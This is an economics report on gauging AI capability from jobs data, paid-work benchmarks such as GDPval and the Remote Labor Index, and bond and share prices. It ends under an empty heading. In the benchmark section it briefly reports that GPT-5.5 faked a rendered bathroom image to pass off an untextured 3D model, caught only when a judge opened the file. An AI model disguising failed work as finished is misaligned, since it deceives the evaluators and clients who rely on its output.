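Pay can rise even when AI takes over most of an occupation's tasks. Suppose 1,000 specialists each review 200 contracts a year, spending ten hours on each contract and earning $100 an hour, for a combined $200 million a year. AI then takes over nine of the ten hours at almost no cost, leaving one hour of judgement that only the specialists can supply. They can then review 2 million contracts a year instead of 200,000.

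With an elasticity of 1.2, clients will buy that many reviews at about $147 each, so the specialists earn $147 an hour. Their combined pay rises by 47% to $294 million, even though AI does 90% of the work on every contract. With an elasticity of 0.8, the price would have to fall to $56 to fill the specialists' time, and their pay would fall by 44%.

If a later model could also do the last hour of work, clients would no longer need the specialists, whose pay would fall towards the price of the AI. Pay in an occupation can therefore rise even when AI is one task away from replacing the people in it.

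### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most prominent evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a rating of how much of an occupation's work language models could affect.

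After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, against 6% across the sample. Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

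Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the size of the shortfall would not determine how capable the AI was. If the young workers' jobs are treated as a separate occupation, the formula gives a 23% rise in output per hour when demand doesn't respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rise would have to be 52%, and with 0.8, output per hour would have to nearly triple. AI would not need to do a whole job to produce any of these increases.

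AI may also have moved work from junior to senior staff. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes how experienced employees could give AI the tasks they used to give beginners and check the results themselves. A law firm might stop hiring trainees because a partner can get a first draft from a model, even if the model could not run a case.

How people use AI in each occupation gives some reason to think AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of queries to Claude to separate delegating a task to AI from working on it with AI. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in delegation, but it had no clear relationship with working together. Young workers' losses were also largest in the states that used Claude most, though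 those states may also have more technology firms and remote workers.

Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that removing an occupation's simple tasks can reduce employment but raise pay, while removing its expert tasks can lower pay. These opposite effects on pay may have cancelled out, and employers may also be slow to change salaries. The payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so a real change in pay might not appear in them.

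*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar fall in government records that link employers and employees. In the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired less. Hiring dropped immediately, which makes the fall harder to attribute to AI, because few firms could have reorganised around a new chatbot within months. Some managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the drop would then be evidence of their expectations, not of what AI could do at the time.

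### Interest rates, overhiring and education

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, consider higher rates a more plausible cause of young workers' difficulties than AI. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms put off expanding, and cancelling a graduate intake is easier than dismissing staff. Many technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have had too many people.

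Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the youngest workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth. The comparison uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| Occupational differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
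| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result, but the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the main cause, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

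Leaving out computer occupations also makes little difference, so overhiring of programmers can't explain the whole gap. But exposed occupations in general did unusually well during the pandemic. Their relative position rose by 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 to explain.

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI. College graduates hold most of the highly exposed jobs, and they make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, adjusting for the share of graduates removes a misleading part of the gap. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the same adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The estimate with all three adjustments has a 95% interval from about −19 to +3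 points, which is too wide to tell the two explanations apart.

The gap may also be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large national survey. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services and disagreed most in education, health and public administration.

### Remote work

People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home. Beginners are probably harder to train remotely, so the growth of remote work could also have reduced junior hiring in these jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined this using 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, it was associated with a large fall in junior hiring, but the association weakened considerably once they also accounted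 for remote work.

Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT can't have caused that part of the decline.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share after they allowed for remote work. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, whereas the payroll study used age. Some jobs with fairly high AI exposure, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk, are mostly done on site. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

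Pay data give more support to remote work as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI exposure. If Mask, Lambert and Schindler are right, the fall in hiring is not evidence either way about whether AI can do juniors' work, since a firm that cuts hiring for another reason may also be leaving a capable system unused.

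An experiment can rule out these rival causes. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff time. They randomly assigned each manager to read about either standardised tasks or tasks that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the second kind were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Interest rates and remote work can't explain the difference, because they affected both groups alike.

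The experiment measures what managers believe they would do, though, and they may be wrong about AI or about their own decisions. Managers at firms with falling revenue also expected AI to reduce their hiring more than other managers did. They may plan to save money with AI, but some may be blaming it for cuts they would make anyway.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the effect in American unemployment. They used a monthly household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 (June to August) with earlier summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people without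 degrees.

There was no significant relative rise in unemployment. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. There was some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

This result can be true even if AI has reduced hiring in exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop counts as employed. In the ADP sample, the loss of exposed jobs lowered total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, but growth in other jobs offset most of this, leaving a fall of 1.9%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* likewise found no pattern of rising AI exposure among the unemployed, but described this as consistent with harm to early-career workers.

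A survey can also miss a fairly large change in a small group. Suppose it reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 6% of them are unemployed. The difference between two summers then has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise from 6% to 8% would not be statistically significant.

Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against the claim that firms had replaced most entry-level graduates by summer 2026. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could do part of those graduates' work.

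### Danish earnings and hours

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied people who already had jobs. They linked surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes over time between workers who did and didn't use AI chatbots, and between workplaces with different chatbot policies. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

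Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. If firms had passed the whole saving on to customers and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, hours would have fallen by just 1.5%. The lack of an effect on jobs therefore adds little to what the small time saving already showed.

An average saving of 3% can also hide much larger savings for some workers. Every worker might have saved 3%, or one in ten might have saved 30% and the rest nothing. In the second case, the chatbots could already do a lot in some jobs or for people who knew how to use them. A salaried employee who finishes early may spend the extra time on other work or a longer break, which would not change her recorded hours or pay.

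Interest rates and falling demand are less of a problem for this study than for comparisons between occupations, because they affect both chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation. But if more successful workers were quicker to try chatbots, their rising pay could hide a harmful effect of the chatbots. The study also provides little evidence about people whom firms never hired, which is where the adjustment appears in American payroll records. It covers chatbots from before late 2025, when programmers began leaving AI agents to work alone on large projects.

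### Online freelancers

Freelance work should change sooner than salaried employment. A client can stop commissioning articles next week, and a writer can lower her price the same day, whereas an employer has to consider contracts, notice periods and morale before cutting jobs or pay.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a fall of about 21% in freelance job postings for writing and programming, and describes it as consistent with early substitution by AI. The estimate appears to come from *Who Is AI Replacing?*, in which Demirci, Hannane and Zhu used data from a large freelancing platform to compare postings for writing and programming with postings for work that depended more on manual skills, before and after ChatGPT's release.

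If AI caused the fall, clients thought AI was good enough for some short, self-contained jobs. That fits the payment records of firms that replaced freelancers with AI at a small fraction of the cost. The fall isn't evidence about longer projects, because clients are less likely to post those as small contracts.

Remote work is a poor alternative explanation, because freelancers on these platforms already worked mostly remotely before ChatGPT. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could still matter if, for example, start-ups short of money cut programming more than other work. Postings are also an imperfect measure of demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling, so postings might fall less than actual work.

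Falling freelance prices need similar care. Suppose a translator used to charge 10 cents a word and translate 500 words an hour. She now corrects 1,500 words of AI translation an hour at 4 cents a word. Her price has fallen by 60%, yet her hourly income has risen from $50 to $60. But if clients order only twice as many words as before, they need a third fewer hours from translators. Judging by price per word alone would therefore make translators who still had work look much worse off than they were, and their hourly income wouldn't reflect the lost hours.

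### The earliest and cleanest signals

Freelance translation, copywriting and small programming jobs should give the earliest signal, because clients can judge much of the work quickly and their decisions show up within weeks. Among employees, changes should appear first in the hiring of beginners.

Software development is one of the hardest occupations to interpret, though many people look there for AI's effects because AI is so good at it. It had a pandemic hiring boom, much of the work can be done from home, and cheaper programming may create a lot of new demand. Bookkeeping and other on-site clerical jobs are easier to interpret because remote work affects them less and a firm needs only one set of accounts however cheap bookkeeping becomes. But older office software has been reducing the number of some of these jobs for decades, so the useful evidence is a change from the earlier trend.

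Output data help distinguish the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. If hours in an occupation fall by 11% while output rises by 12%, people are producing more per hour, as in the first row of the elasticity table. If output and hours both fall by 11%, weak demand is a better explanation. Researchers would still have to check that firms hadn't moved the work abroad or changed its quality.

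Small average effects on employment don't put an upper limit on what AI can do. With an elasticity of 1, AI could double output per hour without changing total hours. Averages also hide effects on small groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even their 19% shortfall barely affects total employment.

Slow adoption also keeps average changes small. If AI could do half of all bookkeeping, but only 4% of firms had used it to halve their bookkeepers' hours, total bookkeeping hours would fall by about 2%.

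## Checking the signals against tests on paid work

Researchers who give a model paid work and judge the result themselves can detect an ability even when adoption is slow. SWE-Lancer, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, all published in 2025, test models on work with a known or estimated price, so people can compare the results with AI revenue.

### How the tests price work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer tests models on freelance software jobs posted on Upwork. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 tasks with $1 million in payouts. A model can be scored by the fees it would have earned, so a $5,000 feature counts as much as fifty $100 repairs. When the test came out, the best models failed most of the tasks.

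*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* offers a similar set of over 1,100 tasks, but with estimated prices. It reports an average price of about $306 and a total of about $1.6 million, although 1,100 tasks at $306 each come to only about $337,000. The $306 may be a median, which could explain the gap, but totals like this need checking before anyone compares them with revenue.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, chooses occupations by total pay. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP and takes up to five of the highest-earning occupations in each, counting only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. That includes $323 billion earned by registered nurses, but GDPval tests only the work nurses do on a computer, so the $3 trillion is more than the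 value of the work tested. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already finished. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that they paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for the brief, the client's files and the finished work. For one project, a freelancer had spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

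| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Average value | $391 | $633 |
| Source of the value | hours × median American wage | price reported by the freelancer |
| What judges decide | which of two unlabelled pieces of work is better | whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
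| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
| Best score found for 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

GDPval's dollar values don't affect its main score, which counts every task equally. The Remote Labor Index reports both the share of projects completed and the money they would have earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

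### The 2026 scores

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval into 60% wins and 14% ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the model scored 67%, while two equally good experts would each score 50% against the other. By that measure, the model was above human level on these tasks.

Newer models appear in a separate ranking based on GDPval's 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ranking doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would beat a human expert.

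Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index probably comes from better testing. At launch, some agents had only an hour for each project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the latest models had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, a second agent to criticise the work, and a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. But more time and software weren't enough on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had already received both and scored only about 4%.

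Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives Fable 5's score as 16.1% instead of 15.8%, a difference of less than one project.

Human judges are still needed to measure the success rate. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety ranked the models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model, which was crude and untextured, to catch this.

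### Why the first results looked so different

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap can't be due to the choice of model.

The judges' instructions differed, but this probably explains little of the gap. A GDPval judge may prefer the expert's report even if the AI's is good enough to use. Other experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, so if the sample was typical, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use. Asking only whether the work was usable would therefore have raised GPT-5's GDPval score and widened the gap.

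Judges of the Remote Labor Index knew which work came from AI and had learned to look for common AI faults, which may have made them stricter. They averaged 11 minutes per comparison, while GDPval's judges took over an hour. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked 50 projects and found no good AI work that the judges had wrongly rejected. Because the sample was small, they could only say that the error rate was probably below 5.8%. The best score at launch could therefore have been as high as about 8%, but not close to 39%.

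The kind of work each test covers matters more. GDPval consists mostly of doing research and producing documents, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index is mainly design, video, audio, architecture and other multimedia work. It leaves out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. This makes the test more useful for tracking progress, but it also means the score understates the share of freelance work AI can do. If writing made up a tenth of freelance work and AI could do all of it, including it would have raised the launch score from 2.5% to about 12%.

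A project can also fail because of one bad part. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model does each acceptably 69% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes only 2.5% of projects. Raising its success on each part to 83% brings the completion rate to about 16%. Some early failures were of this kind. An agent might deliver eight seconds of an eight-minute video, or draw a house that changed appearance between views.

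The longer projects don't clearly explain the low scores. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall for projects that take people longer. A model may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

### What a success rate is worth to a buyer

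A model that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

m + c + (1 − w) × h,

where m is the cost of the model, c the cost of checking, w the model's success rate and h the cost of having the expert do the task.

For GDPval's public tasks, h averages $361 and c averages $86. GPT-5 cost about $0.76 a task and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected cost is

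0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307.

Using GPT-5 saves the buyer $54, or 15%. Comparing only the cost of the model with the cost of the expert would make GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper.

The buyer saves money only if the success rate w is greater than (m + c)/h, which is about 24% here. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, would have raised the cost of the work, while the later o4-mini, at 29%, would have lowered it slightly. Steady improvement in models can therefore produce a sudden rise in sales when they pass this threshold.

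The estimate leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. But it makes AI look less useful than it is in other respects, because it ignores the cost of checking a human expert's work and assumes that a failed draft is worthless.

A similar calculation for the Remote Labor Index is less favourable. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget on a project worth the average $633, it would have to succeed 24% of the time to break even, before counting the cost of checking, but it succeeded only 15.8% of the time. Opus 4.8 had a $50 budget, so it would have to succeed 7.9% of the time, and it succeeded 8.3% of the time. Many attempts probably cost less than the budget, and clients could avoid projects that AI was likely to fail. Still, widespread sales of AI as a replacement for these freelancers would have been surprising in July 2026.

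### When scores and sales disagree

When AI scores well on tests of paid work but AI sales are low, the reason may be that AI is cheap, that firms are slow to adopt it, or that the tests leave out context that real work requires.

GDPval's costs show how much price alone can explain. The seller received only $0.76 for each task GPT-5 attempted, while an expert would have cost $361 per task.

Researchers can check whether missing context is the problem by giving a model less of it. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. Another test, APEX-Agents, gives models investment banking, consulting and legal tasks in folders that also contain irrelevant files. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take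 people only about two hours. The test's designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the low score can't be attributed to missing context alone.

If a model does well with a firm's own files and instructions, and using it would save the firm money even after the cost of checking its work, slow adoption becomes the most likely explanation for low sales.

A low score with high sales often means that people are buying help with work that AI can't complete alone. If AI saves an illustrator five hours on a 30-hour project but can't finish the project itself, it earns no credit on the Remote Labor Index. At the index's average fee of about $22 an hour, those five hours are worth about $110 to her.

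The test may also leave out the work that customers are paying for. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and back-end programming (writing the software that runs on servers), which are both natural uses for language models. This could help explain how Fable 5 scored only 15.8% when OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion a year in August 2026.

### Software development

SWE-Lancer's early results were consistent with AI companies' low revenue. Models failed most of its tasks, and at the start of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of only $6.5 billion from all kinds of work. By August 2026, that run rate had grown 16-fold. A test score could have grown that much only if it had started near zero. A model that went from solving a quarter of SWE-Lancer's tasks to solving all of them would have improved its score only fourfold. Revenue can grow much faster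 because more programmers start using a model once it saves them money, and each of them can give it more work.

If half of the two companies' August revenue came from programming, as assumed earlier, programming brought in $52.5 billion at an annual rate, or about 4% to 6% of what the world's software developers earn. Even if AI had taken over all their work, it would have cost at least 4% of their wages. If a representative test showed that AI could do only half the work, it would have to cost at least 8% of the wages for that half.

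In the study of firms that replaced freelancers with AI, the lower estimate of AI's cost was 3% of what the firms had paid the freelancers. At that price, $52.5 billion would buy more programming than all the world's developers now do. So either programming customers pay more than 3% of the human cost for work that AI takes over, or much of their spending goes on help with work people still do and on software that nobody would have ordered before.

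For the period up to early 2026, AI helping programmers explains the spending on it better than AI replacing them. At the end of that period, METR's tentative results and Amodei's estimate for Anthropic both put the gain from AI at about 20% or less. Programmers could reasonably have paid a lot for a gain of that size. For an American developer earning $148,100 a year, saving 15% of their time is worth about $22,000 a year.

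Newer scores don't show whether AI has since gone from helping programmers to replacing them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* calls the model "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, but the claim compares it with other models, not with the full range of a developer's work. GDPval's public set has only five software tasks, too few for a reliable score in one occupation. The Remote Labor Index covers some web applications and games, but a game can fail because of poor graphics even when the code works.

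A firm could get a better answer by giving a model 100 jobs from its own planned work, with the files and instructions its developers normally receive. If the model finishes 80 of them to the usual standard but the firm uses AI for only 20% of such jobs, slow adoption is a likely reason for the firm's low spending, unless checking the work costs more than the model saves. If the model finishes 80% of freelance jobs but only 30% of the firm's own, it probably lacks abilities or knowledge that the freelance jobs don't require.

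### Costs and work outside the fee

A freelancer's fee covers only part of what a project costs. For a $600 design, a manager might also spend $300 worth of her own time writing the brief, answering questions and checking the result. An AI system that replaced the designer for almost nothing would cut the total cost from $900 to about $300. It could also need more supervision than the designer. If the design infringed a competitor's trademark, the manager would still have to deal with the consequences, and would have no designer to ask for a fix.

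Jobs posted online are also easier to hand over than most work, because someone has already defined the job, separated it from other work and described it to a stranger. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, specialised company software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. Perfect scores on both would not show that AI could do the whole job of an accountant who notices an odd invoice, asks a colleague about it and decides whether to tell the client.

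Brand and Burnham expect that very high scores on such tests would change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. The share of wages affected depends on how much of each job consists of tasks that people could delegate in this way. If such tasks made up 30% of American software developers' work, a perfect score would mean that AI could do tasks accounting for $75 billion of their $250 billion in wages.

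## Reading share prices and interest rates

Share prices and interest rates depend on what investors expect, so they can respond to AI capabilities that don't exist yet. But they reflect capability only indirectly, because shareholders care about future profit and lenders care about how much a repayment will be worth to them when it arrives. For example, news of a system that could do all accounting work would hardly raise its developer's share price if investors expected competition to push the system's price down to cost.

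### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. The paper considers both AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, because an extra $1,000 in 20 years is worth little to someone who will be far richer by then and nothing to someone who will be dead. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

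The simplest version of the argument uses what economists call the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

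With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 1%, the real interest rate is 2%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. If people instead expected a 5% chance of extinction every year, ρ would rise by about five percentage points, and so would the interest rate.

Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

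However, low rates are compatible with a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose growth might jump from 1% to 30% 20 years from now, and ρ and γ are as before. The table shows the yearly real return investors would require on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of the jump in growth | Real return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If the jump happens, the bond's repayment will be worth almost nothing to its owner. A 10% chance of that lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 9%, which adds only 0.3 percentage points to its annual yield. So low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but investors could still see a 10% chance of it.

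### Why rates might not rise

Investors who expect transformative AI may be too few, or control too little money, to move interest rates. A fund manager who expects explosive growth from 2046 can bet against long-term bonds now, but she profits only when other investors agree with her. If that takes 15 years, her clients may leave before then. The bet is even less attractive to someone who expects extinction, because it pays only if other investors become afraid while there is still time to spend the winnings. Most households also can't borrow against the wealth they expect from AI, since banks lend against salaries and houses.

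Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates wouldn't move if everybody were short-sighted, but point out that far-sighted financial markets would be enough to move them even if consumers were short-sighted. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

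Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people save more when they might end up poor. With one common assumption about how growth varies, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V,

where V is the variance of growth. If γ is 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. Increasing the standard deviation of growth from zero to 10 percentage points lowers it by two. AI that made people slightly more optimistic and much less certain could therefore leave rates where they were.

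The rule also assumes that people value extra money less as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones. A tenth television adds little to anyone's life, but a treatment that reverses ageing might be worth saving for however rich people had become. Chow and colleagues agree that new goods of this kind could keep rates from rising. Rates might also not rise if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still discourage saving.

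Other effects could raise rates further. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. This raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how US government bond yields respond to news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and also from 30 days before to 30 days after. They compared these changes with those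 around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates in the same years.

Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop. After a correction for testing many maturities, randomly chosen dates produced changes as extreme about 4% of the time for the 15-day window and 13% for the 30-day window.

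To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from the website Metaculus of when general AI would arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, and the other releases had no significant effect. Dropping any single release made little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases were in 2025, when the windows overlapped so much that it is difficult to separate the effect of one release from that of the next, or from other news.

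Yields therefore moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about AI. In the Ramsey rule with γ at 2, the average change is equivalent to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Over 30 releases, these falls add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. Investors seem unlikely to have become that much gloomier about growth during an AI boom, and the researchers call the estimates surprisingly large.

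They discuss three other explanations:

- The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares. Other savers might then expect to be poorer and buy more bonds, even if the economy as a whole grows faster.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which increases the demand for safe investments.
- Faster growth may make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose this explanation.

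The price of insurance against an American government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against the third explanation. The data can't show which of the others is right. All of the explanations imply that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but the fall in yields doesn't show how capable they expect it to become.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. The response of yields may therefore depend on who is likely to profit from a model as well as on how capable it is.

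*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examined whether AI explains the general rise in real interest rates. It used estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many of these estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the 30-year bond example, a rise of that size would fit a 27% chance of explosive growth, so AI is a possible explanation.

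But the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during the three-day windows around 26 AI releases, so AI news on those dates can't explain the rise. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of it, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

The study only partly confirms Andrews and Farboodi's result, because it uses nearly the same release dates. The falls also average only about 0.01 points per release, roughly a tenth of what Andrews and Farboodi found over longer windows. The difference may arise because investors learn about models before release and take weeks to respond, or because the longer windows include unrelated news.

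Officials at the US Federal Reserve also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because firms will want more capital and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Companies borrowing to build data centres could also cause a large rise in rates, whether or not the systems in them turn out to be capable.

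### Anthropic's changing valuation

Chow and colleagues consider share prices an even less reliable guide than interest rates. Fast growth could raise profits, but it could also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in Nvidia's shares around the releases that moved bonds.

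Anthropic's valuation shows how much a share price can change for reasons other than capability. In October 2026, Reuters reported that some current and prospective investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Anthropic had disclosed financial details at an investor event, but there was no reported change in its models.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

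| 2026 | Share price | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October, some investors' estimate | | $2.0 trillion |
| A week later | | $1.5 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, closing price | $97 | $1.75 trillion |

The last value assumes the same number of shares as the valuation at the offer price. In two days, the company's estimated value rose by a third and then lost half of that gain, although its models had not changed.

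### What goes into a valuation

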